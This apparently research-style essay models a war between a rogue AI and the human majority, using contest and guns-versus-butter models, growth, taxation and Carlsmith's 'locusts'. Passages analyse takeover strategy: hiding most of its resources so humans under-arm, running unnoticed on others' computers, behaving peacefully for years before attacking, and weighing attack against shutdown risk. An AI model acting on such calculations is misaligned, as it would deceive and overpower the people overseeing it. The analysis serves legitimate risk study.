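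A small rogue can match a much richer opponent's effort if they are fighting over something small. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, from the same lecture course, models two equally skilled nations disputing an outside resource of fixed value, again with m = 1. They make equal efforts as long as the poorer one's wealth is at least a quarter of the resource's value. A rogue with one unit could therefore match a majority with 99 in a dispute over four units, but not in a conflict over everything that both sides own or produce.

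### When resources matter again

Even when neither side runs out, the strong form of the paradox holds only if both sides are risk-neutral and neither side's contribution to output makes the other's more productive, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas. If either condition fails, the side with more resources tends to make more guns and is more likely to win.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997) study this more general setting in *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*. They find that a side's share of income rises with its initial resources but falls with various improvements in its productivity. Being less productive is therefore still an advantage, but being richer is now an advantage too.

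Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the rogue's productive input times the majority's, so neither side can produce anything without the other. At m = 1, a rogue with 30 of 100 units of resources makes 16.8 guns and the majority makes 29.4. The rogue wins 36% of the time, compared with 50% when the inputs add up. This is the weak form of the paradox, since the rogue's chance of winning is still higher than its 30% share of resources.

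In this example, the rogue never puts all its resources into arming, however poor it is, because output would then fall to zero. A rogue with 1% of total resources puts 65% of its share into arming, the majority puts in about 11% of its own, and the rogue wins 5.9% of the time. This result assumes that the human economy would stop completely without the rogue's contribution. That might be roughly true of an AI that already ran the power grid, but not of one that had only taken over some servers.

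Risk aversion is less certain to help the richer side. If the loser gets nothing and both sides dislike risk equally, each faces the same trade-off between a better chance of winning and a smaller prize, so in the additive model they still make the same number of guns. Resources matter more if each side keeps some of what it owns after a defeat. A poor side may then hesitate to spend the little it would have left, while a rich side can more easily bear losing the same amount. A rogue AI that expected humans to shut it down after a defeat would not have this reason to hold back.

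The effect of opportunity cost also depends on whether the opponents are individuals or groups. Lopez Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, model people who fight over resources within their own group while cooperating against other groups. Within a group, less productive people have the advantage because they give up less output by arming. Between groups, the more productive group has the advantage because it can more easily mobilise resources against outsiders. They argue that this helps explain why unproductive individuals can live well at the expense of productive ones, while more developed societies have usually defeated less developed ones.

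Skaperdas and Syropoulos, by contrast, report that their results extend to conflicts between two groups whose members act separately, as long as nobody leaves the fighting to others. Hausken (2012), in *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups*, finds the paradox of power only for particular combinations of decisiveness within and between groups, and says it is more often absent. The disagreement is about how well a group can get its members to contribute.

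A conflict between a rogue AI and the aligned majority would be much more like a conflict between groups, since the rogue would not be cooperating with humans against anyone else. On Lopez Cruz and Torrens's account, the majority's productivity would then be an advantage, as long as people could agree to put enough of their output into the conflict.

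## When one side spends everything on the conflict

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the guns-versus-butter model, a rogue with no more than a quarter of all resources does best by spending everything it has on guns, as long as m is 1 and the two sides are equally productive. Its effort then equals its resource share s, and the only remaining question is how much the majority should spend on guns.

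At m = 1 the answer can be derived by hand. The formulas and figures below for different values of s, W, f and m are original calculations based on the guns-versus-butter model, not published estimates. They leave out the resources the rogue would need to keep itself running.

### The majority's best reply

Set total resources to 1, so that the rogue has s and the majority has 1 − s. The majority makes H guns and turns the remaining 1 − s − H into butter, which it gets to consume only if it wins. At m = 1 it wins with probability H/(H + s), so on average it consumes

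H/(H + s) × (1 − s − H)

As before, the majority does best to keep arming until one more gun gains it as much, through a better chance of keeping its butter, as it loses in butter given up:

s/(H + s)² × (1 − s − H) = H/(H + s)

Multiplying both sides by (H + s)² and collecting terms leaves s = (H + s)². The majority's best reply is therefore

H = √s − s

The rogue wins with probability s/(s + H), and since s + H equals √s, this is

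p = √s

| Rogue's share of resources | Rogue's chance of winning | Majority's guns, as a share of all resources | Majority's commitment | Commitment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 33 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 22% | 17.4% | 18.3% | 5.5 |
| 25% | 50% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 3 |

If both sides committed the same fraction of their resources, a rogue's chance of winning would equal its share of all resources, s. The difference in commitment multiplies that chance by 1/√s, which is 2 for a rogue with a quarter of the resources, 10 for one with 1%, and 32 for one with 0.1%. Small rogues gain most in relative terms because the majority commits least against them, but they still lose nearly all the time.

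A rogue with 1% of resources has a 10% chance of winning, the same as in the fixed-prize contest when the majority's stake was 100 units. As with two equal sides, the smaller prize and the lower expected cost of a gun cancel out. They do so for any rogue share s, because the remaining butter and the majority's chance of winning both equal 1 − √s.

Even with 99 times the rogue's resources, the majority does better by accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing everything than by spending more to reduce it. If it spends 9% of all resources on guns, it has 90% left to consume and keeps it 90% of the time, for an average of 81%. Spending 19% would reduce the rogue's chance to 5% but lower the average to 76%. Spending 49% would reduce the chance to 2% and the average to 49%, and reducing the chance to 1% would leave nothing to consume.

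The majority tolerates these odds because it would lose only its current output if defeated. In the model, losing a unit of butter to the rogue is exactly as bad as never having made it. The model leaves out deaths and any future the majority could lose.

The calculation also assumes that the majority knows how large the rogue is. If the rogue has 1% of all resources but the majority thinks it has 0.1%, the majority will spend only 3.1% of all resources on guns, and the rogue will win 25% of the time instead of 10%. A rogue known to have 6% would also win about 25% of the time, so hiding nine-tenths of its resources would help this rogue about as much as openly growing to six times its size.

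### When defeat costs more than output

The survival stake W is what the majority would lose in defeat beyond its current output, as a multiple of all resources in the model. It covers people's lives and everything they would have produced and enjoyed later. With W included, the majority's average payoff becomes

H/(H + s) × (1 − s − H) − s/(H + s) × W

Adding the constant W to this expression doesn't change which H is best, and it turns the payoff into

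H/(H + s) × (1 + W − s − H)

This is the earlier expression with 1 + W in place of 1, so the same steps give

H = √(s(1 + W)) − s

p = √(s/(1 + W))

For a rogue with 1% of all resources, the results are as follows.

| Survival stake W | Rogue's chance of winning | Majority's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 19% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 32% |
| 24 | 2.0% | 49% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 100% |

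At W = 99 the majority also spends everything, and the rogue falls back to the 1% it would have with equal commitment. Against a rogue with a share s of all resources, the majority spends everything once W reaches 1/s − 1. Its survival stake would have to be 999 against a rogue with 0.1% of all resources, but only 19 against a rogue with 5%.

In the last row, neither side produces anything. A rogue that wanted only current output would keep some resources out of the conflict, because there would be no output to win. The row makes sense only if the rogue also wants what it could do with the world after winning, which is likely for an AI with long-run goals.

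A plausible W is easier to judge if total resources stand for one year of world output. W is then the number of further years of output that people would lose. If defeat meant losing all future output, and people discounted the future at 5% a year, W would be 20. The majority would commit 45% of its resources and the rogue would win 2.2% of the time. At a discount rate of 1%, W would be 100 and the majority would spend everything. These figures leave out whatever people think their lives are worth beyond what they produce.

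The majority's fear of defeat has a surprisingly weak effect on the rogue's chance of winning. Raising W from 0 to 10 makes defeat eleven times as bad for the majority but lowers the rogue's chance only from 10% to 3%, because guns have diminishing returns. The majority's first 9 units of guns lower that chance from 100% to 10%, and the next 10 units lower it by only another 5 percentage points.

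### A floor under consumption

A majority that would like to commit everything may be unable to, because people have to eat. Suppose a fraction f of its resources, the consumption floor, stays with human welfare whatever happens. The majority can then make at most (1 − f)(1 − s) guns, and the rogue's chance of winning cannot fall below

s/(s + (1 − f)(1 − s))

At s = 1%, this lower limit is 2.0% if the floor is half of the majority's resources and 9.2% if the floor is nine-tenths. The 9.2% figure matches Christiano's example, although humans in that example wanted to spend a tenth of their resources, and here they can't spend more than that.

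The floor matters only when the majority wants to spend more than the floor allows. The table combines the two extensions for a rogue with 1% of all resources.

| Survival stake | No floor | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| W = 10 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| W = 99 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.2% |

With no survival stake, the majority would commit only 9.1% of its resources to the conflict, so a floor that reserves nine-tenths for other uses makes no difference. That floor binds once the survival stake, W, exceeds about 0.2. Above that point, a higher W no longer raises the majority's spending, and the rogue's chance of winning stays at 9.2%. A floor of one half binds only when W exceeds about 24.

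Against a larger rogue, the floor can limit how much the majority commits even if the majority stands to lose only its output. Facing a rogue with 5% of all resources, the majority would commit 18% of its own. If it can spare only 10%, the rogue's chance of winning rises from 22% to 34%.

The floor also makes it more worthwhile to take resources from the rogue. Without a floor, halving the rogue's share reduces its chance of winning by only 29%, because the majority responds by spending less. A majority that is already spending everything above its floor doesn't cut back in this way, so halving a small rogue's share roughly halves its chance. With f = 0.9 and a large survival stake, a rogue with 1% of all resources would win 9.2% of the time, and one with 0.5% would win 4.8% of the time.

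### More and less decisive contests

The square root appears only at m = 1. For other values of m, the condition for the majority's best reply is

H = m × p × (1 + W − s − H)

where p is the rogue's chance of winning, which itself depends on H. This has no equally simple solution for most values of m, but one can solve it numerically. For a rogue with 1% of all resources and no consumption floor:

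| m | Majority's commitment (W = 0) | Rogue's chance (W = 0) | Rogue's chance (W = 10) | Rogue's chance if both sides are all-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 24% | 11% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 10% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |

A more decisive contest is bad for the rogue, but not nearly as bad as the last column suggests. At m = 2, a majority that went all-in would have only a one-in-10,000 chance of losing. A majority with no survival stake doesn't go all-in, because a fairly small military commitment gives it a large advantage in a decisive contest and it would rather consume the rest of its resources. It commits 5.7% of them, less than at m = 1. This makes the commitment ratio 17.5 and gives the rogue a 3% chance of winning, compared with 1% when m was 2 and the ratio was fixed at 10.

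For a small rogue and W = 0, a good approximation to its chance of winning is

p ≈ (s/m)^(m/(m + 1))

The exponent is one third at m = 0.5, one half at m = 1 and two thirds at m = 2, and it approaches 1 as m grows. As a rogue gets smaller, its chance of winning therefore falls faster in a decisive contest than in a noisy one.

This matters for very small rogues, because the square root gives them implausibly high chances of winning. At m = 1, a group with a millionth of the world's resources would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over everything. Many groups of that size have existed, some of them fanatical, and none has taken over the world. The comparison is imperfect, since most of them weren't trying to and they couldn't copy themselves. But it suggests that m is above 1 for very unequal opponents, or that an attempt has no chance at all below some minimum size. At m = 2, the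 same group's chance would be about 0.006%. This problem affects the figures for a rogue with 1% of resources less than those for one with 0.1%, but the true chance for a rogue with 1% could still be well below 10%.

### An attack-and-defence model

The guns-versus-butter model treats the two sides alike, and the winner takes whatever both have produced. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) studies a contest in which one side attacks and the other defends. If the attacker wins, it takes the defender's butter and keeps its own. If the defender wins, each side consumes what it produced. So the attacker's butter is never at risk, and the defender fights only to keep what it has. The model uses the ratio form with m = 1 and lets the cost of a gun differ between the two sides.

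They find that an attacker with few enough resources produces no butter at all. It puts everything into guns, while the defender puts in only part of what it has. With the cost of a gun set to 1 on both sides, the defender's reply to an attacker with resources E_A is

x_D = √(E_A² + E_A × E_D) − E_A

where E_D is the defender's own resources. Replacing E_A with s and E_D with 1 − s gives √s − s, which is the majority's best reply from above. The attacker's chance of winning is √s as well. The two models agree because the defender's problem is the same in both. It faces an attacker that has spent everything, and it keeps its remaining butter only if it wins.

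In one of the paper's examples, the attacker has 1 unit of resources and the defender has 8. The attacker spends its whole unit and the defender spends 2, so the attacker wins a third of the time with a ninth of the resources. Being better at making guns also helps the attacker. A rogue with 1% of all resources would win 10% of the time if both sides were equally good at making guns, and just under 20% of the time if it could make four times as many guns per unit of resources as the majority. So for a small rogue, a fourfold advantage in making weapons is worth about as much as four times the resources.

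The attacker stops spending everything on the conflict sooner than it would in the guns-versus-butter model, because it keeps its own butter even if it loses. Finding the exact point takes some care, because one of the formulas Chowdhury and Topolyan print does not satisfy their own equilibrium conditions. For an attacker with resources to spare and equal costs, the printed formulas give an attack of 0.309 and a defence of 0.276, as fractions of the defender's resources. At those values, one more unit of attack would gain the attacker only 0.58 units of butter on average but would use up 1, so it would do better to attack less.

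Solving their conditions directly gives a different attack. If x is the defence as a fraction of the defender's resources, the conditions reduce to

5x² − 5x + 1 = 0

The relevant solution is x = 0.276, so the printed value for the defence is correct. The corresponding attack is x²/(1 − 2x), or 0.171. At these values, each side gains exactly as much from an extra unit of effort as it gives up. The attacker therefore spends everything on the conflict as long as its resources are at most 17.1% of the defender's, or 14.6% of the total.

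The mistake does not affect the result for poor attackers, and the paper's separate condition for when an attacker spends everything gives the correct 17.1%. But it does affect two other findings. Chowdhury and Topolyan find no equilibrium in a range of cases, but with the corrected attack, those cases have one. They also conclude that a defender with the resources to match its attacker makes the greater effort only if its guns cost less than three quarters of what the attacker's cost. By the corrected formula, it does so as long as its guns cost less than twice what the attacker's cost.

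They cite Ukraine as a defender that made the greater effort. Its military spending in 2024 was 34% of GDP, compared with 7.1% for Russia. But effort in their model is the total number of guns, not the share of resources spent on them, and Russia spent more in total, $149 billion to Ukraine's $64.7 billion. These figures are better evidence that the poorer side in a war commits a larger share of its resources, whether it is attacking or defending.

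Their example of an attacker that puts everything into the conflict is Hamas. They cite estimates that it had about $600 million a year for military purposes and gave priority to rockets, training and tunnels, while outside donors funded much of Gaza's civilian spending. If that is right, Hamas could specialise in fighting partly because others were paying for civilian needs. An AI running on computers that other people paid for would be in a similar position.

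### Choosing to spend everything

In both of these models, the rogue chooses to put all its resources into the conflict. It could make butter and would value having it, but every unit of its resources is better used on guns. A rogue might also put everything into the conflict because it has no other use for its resources, in which case it would not be choosing between guns and butter.

Game theorists call resources of the second kind "use it or lose it". The standard example is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Unused troops are worth nothing, so both commanders always use everything they have.

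Roberson and Kvasov (2012), in *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game*, change this assumption so that unspent resources keep their value. In the working-paper version, Roberson and Kvasov (2010) show that three outcomes are possible when the two sides' resources are not too unequal for the number of battlefields. If the battlefields are worth little, neither side spends everything. If they are worth more, only the weaker side does. If they are worth a great deal, both do. When only the weaker side is all-in, the fraction of battlefields it wins is

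√(X/(2V))

where X is its resources and V is the total value of the battlefields. This is another square root, although the rule for winning a battlefield is completely different from the ratio form.

Their formulas measure how much the rogue gains when the majority has other uses for its resources. Suppose a rogue with 1 unit of resources faces a majority with 99 on 200 equally valuable battlefields, worth 100 units in total. If unspent resources keep their value, the majority spends 7.1 units and the rogue wins 7.1% of the battlefields. If unspent resources are worthless, the majority spends all 99 units and the rogue wins 0.5%. The rogue spends its one unit in both cases, so the 14-fold difference comes entirely from the majority having other uses for its resources.

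The rogue does so well because the majority can't predict which battlefields it will contest. When the majority has other uses for its resources, the rogue sends nothing to about 86% of the battlefields and concentrates on the rest. In a single all-pay contest, the majority could have outspent it.

Kaźmierowski (2024), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, shows that adding one battlefield turns any Blotto game in which resources are costly into one in which they are use-it-or-lose-it. Each side sends to the new battlefield whatever it does not spend on the others, and what it wins there is the cost it has avoided. On this view, feeding and housing people is an extra front on which the majority always has to fight. A rogue with no other use for its resources has nothing to gain on that front and can send everything to the others.

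While the rogue is small, its reason for spending everything doesn't affect its chance of winning, because the majority responds the same way to any opponent that will spend s. The reason matters once the rogue is large enough that it might prefer to hold something back, as the following chances of winning at m = 1 and W = 0 show.

| Rogue's share of resources | No other use for its resources | Wants butter, loses it all in defeat | Wants butter, keeps its own in defeat |
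|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 38% |

The middle column shows results from the guns-versus-butter model, and the last column shows results from Chowdhury and Topolyan's model with the corrected attack. A rogue with half of all resources wins 71% of the time if it has nothing else to spend them on, and 38% of the time if it has a productive economy that it would keep after a failed attack.

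In the fixed-prize contest, a rogue AI with other uses for its resources spent everything only if its stake was high enough. A rogue with no other use for them would spend everything however small the prize.

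## Whether a rogue AI has anything else to spend on

Assuming that a rogue AI has no other use for its resources is a simplification. It needs electricity to run its chips and has to replace them as they wear out. Resources it uses for fighting can't also go into growth, and if it wants to use the world after winning, some of the world has to survive the fight. Each of these could keep it from committing everything to fighting, which would weaken its main advantage over the majority.

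### Upkeep

The results for an all-in rogue left out upkeep, which is what an AI must spend on power, hardware and hosting to go on running. If upkeep takes a fraction u of the rogue's resources, it can fight with s(1 − u) rather than s. At m = 1 and with no survival stake, the majority's best reply to this smaller effort gives the rogue a chance of winning of

p = √( s(1 − u) / (1 − su) )

With u = 0 this is √s, as before. The table is for a rogue with 1% of all resources. The middle column uses the formula, and the last column assumes the majority commits a tenth of its resources whatever the rogue does.

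| Upkeep, as a share of the rogue's resources | Rogue's chance if the majority chooses its best reply | Rogue's chance if the majority always commits a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.2% |
| 25% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

When the majority chooses its best reply, upkeep has to take three quarters of the rogue's resources to halve the rogue's chance of winning, because the majority spends less against a weaker opponent. A majority that always commits a tenth of its resources benefits more from the rogue's upkeep. When upkeep takes 90% of the rogue's resources, both sides commit a tenth of what they have, and the rogue's chance falls back to 1%.

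The majority's machines also need power and repairs. If upkeep takes the same fraction from both sides, the rogue still has a share s of what remains and a √s chance of winning. Upkeep therefore lowers the rogue's chance of winning only if it takes a larger fraction of the rogue's resources than of the majority's, and it isn't obvious that it would. Christiano notes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that values implemented in machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, which might be a greater or smaller weakness than humanity's dependence on ecosystems.

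The yearly cost of hardware depends on how long it lasts. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on who will own the world's wealth once machines can do all the work, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that most equipment lasts a decade or two. They expect that to shorten as machines become more complex and go out of date faster. Replacing equipment that lasts ten years costs about a tenth of its value each year, or a fifth if it lasts five years. But in a conflict of a few months, a rogue AI could put off these replacements.

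A rogue AI couldn't put off paying for electricity, but it could use less by switching off copies of itself that it didn't need, whereas people can't stop eating for the duration of a war. Electricity for the chips that plan and carry out an attack counts as part of the AI's effort, not its upkeep. If the AI runs unnoticed on other people's computers, the majority pays for its upkeep.

The price of compute also matters to a rogue that rents its chips. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel remarked that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though much better chips are now available. He attributed this to the same chip doing more valuable work as AI models improve. Higher rental prices raise the upkeep of a rogue that rents chips, and they raise the income that a rogue with its own chips gives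 up by using them to fight. But a rogue that owns chips could also rent them out and spend the income on weapons.

### Paid work

An AI with a job may have more to lose from misbehaving, because the computing capacity it diverts from its work earns nothing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) includes this cost in a model of a whole economy, where firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. It values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task, so it diverts capacity until the profit lost from diverting one more unit matters as much to it as the score gained.

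Market prices limit diversion in this model. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, so each further unit of diversion gives up more profit.

A second effect works against this. Diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output but leaves the agents' scores untouched. The more likely the disaster, the less an agent expects to gain from useful work, so an AI that expects other AIs to wreck the economy gives up very little by joining them. In one numerical example, where the disaster would destroy 99% of output, Pinter finds three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% and 87% of their capacity. By the model's formula, the risk of disaster is about 14% in the first and 99% in the last. The agents have the same goals in all three and differ only in what they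 expect one another to do.

In this model, misaligned agents can divert nothing in equilibrium if they put a small enough weight on the score. In the numerical example, when the weight is about 36% above the highest level that allows this, the only equilibrium has high diversion.

Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply a single equilibrium with little diversion. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and it is very weak evidence about how real AI agents would behave.

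The model applies less well to a rogue AI that already has its own resources. Pinter's agents care about their firm's profit, perhaps because it pays for their computing, in which case they work to cover their upkeep. An agent that didn't care about profit would divert everything. Pinter's agents never do, because firms in the model can't produce anything without AI, which makes the last unit of useful work extremely valuable.

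### Carrying on as before

A rogue AI that attacks may also give up a tolerable life under human control. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI earns one unit of reward for every time step it keeps running. If it cooperates, it risks being shut down at each step. If it attacks, it takes a one-time penalty, always wins and then runs forever.

Suppose the risk of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, meaning that it values each step's reward 1% less than the previous one's. Cooperating is then worth 50.25 units, and a takeover without losses is worth 99. The AI should attack if it would lose less than the difference, 48.75 units, by fighting. For a less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the threshold is 3.74 units.

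These thresholds are high because the attack can't fail. If a failed attack led to shutdown, an AI in the first example would need a better than 51% chance of success (50.25 divided by 99) to attack, even if attacking used up no resources. A rogue with 1% of all resources has around a 10% chance of winning, so it would do better to cooperate unless it expected at least a 9% risk of shutdown per step.

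This rogue has a lot to lose because it wants only to keep running. If its reward were proportional to the resources it controlled, winning would raise that reward from one unit per step to 100. A 10% chance of winning would then be worth 990 units, compared with about 50 for cooperating. So an AI with modest goals gives up a lot by fighting, while one that wants everything gives up little.

### Growing before fighting

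A rogue that wants everything may still have a reason not to fight yet, because it could invest its resources and fight later with more. Suppose each unit of resources earns a return r per year, and each side's resources grow at r times the fraction of that return it reinvests. Write k_A for the rogue's fraction and k_H for the majority's. After t years of continuous growth,

rogue's resources / majority's resources = s/(1 − s) × e^(r(k_A − k_H)t)

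With a return of 30%, a rogue that reinvests everything grows by 30% a year, and a majority that reinvests a quarter grows by 7.5%. The ratio of the rogue's resources to the majority's therefore grows by 22.5% a year. A rogue that starts with 1/99 of the majority's resources has 1/9 after about 11 years and as much as the majority after about 20.

If the rogue spends half of its returns on fighting, the ratio grows by only 7.5% a year, and reaching 1/9 takes 32 years. If it spends three quarters, it never gains on the majority at all. This is the opportunity cost of fighting early. (The calculation leaves out whatever the fighting might win or destroy.)

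Reaching 1/9 takes longer when returns are lower:

| Return per year | Rogue reinvests everything | Rogue reinvests half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 years | 192 years |
| 30% | 11 years | 32 years |
| 100% | 3.2 years | 9.6 years |

A rogue AI that has to hide probably can't make the best investments, so it may earn a lower return than the majority. If it earns 10% while the majority earns 30%, it needs 96 years to reach 1/9 even if it reinvests everything, and at 7.5% it makes no progress. Wear on equipment slows both sides' growth equally if their machines last equally long, so it matters less than one might expect.

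Waiting also gives humans more time to find the rogue and shut it down. At m = 1, an all-in rogue's chance of winning is √s, so growing from 1% to 10% of all resources raises that chance from 10% to 32%. If the risk of discovery is 5% a year, the rogue has a 59% chance of lasting the 11 years this growth takes, and its overall chance of winning is 19%. If the risk is 20% a year, its overall chance is below 4%, so it would do better to attack at once, with a 10% chance.

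In this example, a small rogue AI gains by waiting only if its risk of being caught is below about 11% a year, because √s grows at about that rate, half the rate of s. In a more decisive contest with m = 2, resources matter more, and the threshold is about 15%.

Growth therefore affects when a rogue AI commits everything to the conflict more than whether it does. An AI that plans to do so in ten years could spend the first nine running a profitable business. Its peaceful behaviour in those years would be poor evidence that it had other uses for its resources.

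### The most patient owner

In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient people would save more than others and eventually own all the capital, while everyone else lived at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that can't borrow against their future wages. The less patient households in his model end up with no capital and live on their wages.

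Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI would take away the wages too. Capital currently needs workers, so as rich people accumulate more machines, each additional machine earns less and each worker earns more. This limits how unequal incomes can become. Once machines can replace workers completely, that no longer happens, and almost everything ends up with those who were richest at the time of the transition, saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

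A rogue AI that reinvested everything would meet the last two conditions but not the first. If humans with equally long horizons started with more, the rogue could never overtake them. Suppose a tenth of the majority's resources belong to people or institutions that also reinvest everything and earn the same return. They start with 9.9 units and the rogue with 1, and that ratio never changes. As everyone else's share shrinks towards zero, the rogue's share rises towards 1/10.9, or about 9.2%. If such savers held only a hundredth of the majority's resources, the rogue would end up with about half of all resources.

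It is uncertain whether many people would save like this. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said someone who never tires of accumulating capital will save more and eventually hold most of the wealth. In his view, this hasn't happened because rich people die, and their heirs squander the fortune or their foundations spend it. An AI doesn't have to die. Imas agreed that an intrinsic desire to accumulate would concentrate wealth in this way, but said people don't usually have such preferences. He expects the rich to consume more once they have had enough of what capital can buy and returns fall.

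The speed of this process depends on several easily confused assumptions. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to the essay, includes among them how quickly equipment wears out and how much investment returns differ. Trammell and Patel themselves expect rich investors to earn higher returns than poor ones, which would favour the majority over a small rogue. But a majority that reinvested only a quarter of its returns would need to earn 120% a year to grow as fast as a rogue that earned 30% and reinvested everything.

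### A one-time advantage?

Christiano considered the AI's greater concern for the future a one-time advantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he adds that the majority might take back that advantage, for example by taxing savers.

Whether the rogue gains its advantage only once depends on which resources humans draw on for their consumption. Suppose they set aside a tenth of their resources for the long run and never touch it. That fund grows as fast as the rogue's resources, so the rogue's advantage stays at the original factor of ten. If they instead keep everything in one fund and consume three quarters of the returns each year, the rogue's advantage grows every year. Christiano's description fits the first arrangement, while most governments and households behave more like the second.

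Wei Dai called Christiano's treatment "too glib". He wasn't sure the advantage would occur only once, and he thought humanity could lose "much of the potential value of the universe" even if it did. He argued that people might conclude, after enough reflection, that they should have cared far more about the long run than they do now. If so, what they spend on themselves today is a mistake that an unaligned AI can exploit. He also pointed out that people's values may be inconsistent over time, so a plan to set resources aside might not last. Christiano replied that he also worried about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future.

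The less humans set aside for the long run, the more influence they lose. If a rogue AI has 1% of all resources, humans keep most of the influence by reserving a tenth of theirs, but only half by reserving a hundredth. Dai's warning is therefore justified if people save very little for the distant future, even if Christiano is right that the loss happens only once.

A tax would have to be very high to reverse this. To hold the rogue at 1% in the example with a 30% return, governments would have to take three quarters of its returns every year. Trammell and Patel consider both a progressive tax on capital and a rule that forces the rich to spend a minimum amount, and they see capital flight as the main obstacle. Because equipment wears out, owners can leave a high-tax country by building replacements elsewhere. If two countries start with equal capital, the lower-tax country has twice as much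 as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, and in less than a year at a 100% return. New technology might also let owners put productive machines in international waters or in space, where no country could tax them.

A rogue AI would be especially likely to evade the tax, since its owner is not a person whom a court can summon. If it did, the tax could make matters worse by slowing the growth of wealth held by human savers, who would otherwise keep pace with it. Taxation works only if the majority can find the rogue AI, and in that case the majority has other options. Christiano notes that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing harm without competing with it.

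### Paperclips and locusts

So far we have assumed that the rogue AI wants resources in order to use them. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no interest in comfort or leisure, so it can save more than humans do. But it still has a reason to avoid waste, because any metal or energy it uses for fighting can't go into paperclips.

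A human group that cares about the long run can therefore copy a rogue AI's strategy. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally build. The paperclip maximiser gains on humans only if they are less patient or less willing to save. Both sides would also prefer a race that wasted less, so they have something to negotiate about.

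Carlsmith's locusts want to grow and consume as fast as possible, and have no other use for resources. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't do this, because it would lose a galaxy's worth of paperclips. Humans would fall behind the locust unless they copied it, and copying it would mean burning everything they hoped to live on. Negotiation doesn't help either, because the locust wants the waste. Carlsmith imagines it enjoying an arms race for the same reason.

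In the fixed-prize contest, a locust's unit cost of effort is close to zero, since it would have used up the resources anyway. But if it is small, this gives it no extra advantage in an immediate fight. A locust with 1% of the world's resources can spend at most that 1%, and a paperclip maximiser of the same size can spend just as much if it commits everything. The locust gains an advantage over a long race, because the paperclip maximiser must eventually stop expanding to make any paperclips, while the locust never has to stop.

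Small differences in speed could matter a great deal at that scale. At half the speed of light, a journey of a billion light years takes two billion years, and a ship travelling 1% faster would arrive about 20 million years earlier. The advantage disappears if every civilisation can reach the same top speed with few resources, because using more would then gain nothing. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics and that some people he knows are very optimistic about it.

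One commenter under Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts completely unconstrained would reduce the future's value by about 20%. The usual argument for a defensive advantage is that space is vast, so whoever settles a place first can protect it with few resources against attackers who have to travel a long way. The 80% is one person's guess, and the 20% depends on assuming that locusts would take everything if attackers had the advantage and almost nothing otherwise.

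That assumption is doubtful, because a defensive advantage protects whoever arrives first. It would help locusts keep any galaxies they reached before humans did, just as it would help humans keep the ones they had already settled. The same commenter warned that a race to launch space probes might penalise people who wanted time to reflect. The commenter also worried that a small group might be able to start vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything regardless of any defensive advantage.

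Locusts may also never exist. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick the one value system that humans can't outcompete, and that the process that produces real competitors may not produce it. He also describes how competition could gradually push AIs towards locust-like values. If valuing growth or power slightly for its own sake gives an AI a slight advantage over others, repeated competition could favour AIs that value them more and more.

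His main remedy is to prevent such values from arising or to stop anyone who holds them from becoming powerful. That might mean limits on reproduction, military build-up or settling space, and he worries that the authority needed to enforce them could become tyrannical or halt progress. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of such control. This control would be easiest to apply while a locust-like AI was small, because its preference for waste wouldn't yet make it harder to defeat than another rogue AI of the same size.

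## What human welfare costs the majority

In Christiano's example, humans keep nine tenths of their resources out of the contest. That share could be what people need to stay alive, what they usually consume, or what they would refuse to give up even if they thought they might lose. These amounts are very different, so the rogue's chances depend heavily on which one the majority holds back when it commits the rest.

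### Bare subsistence

Political scientists face a similar question when they compare how heavily states arm. Of two states with the same GDP, the one with more people has less to spend on weapons, because it has more mouths to feed. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) therefore measured a state's means by its surplus domestic product, which is what remains of GDP after everyone has enough to survive on. Our World in Data quotes the definition:

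surplus = GDP − (365 × daily subsistence cost × population)

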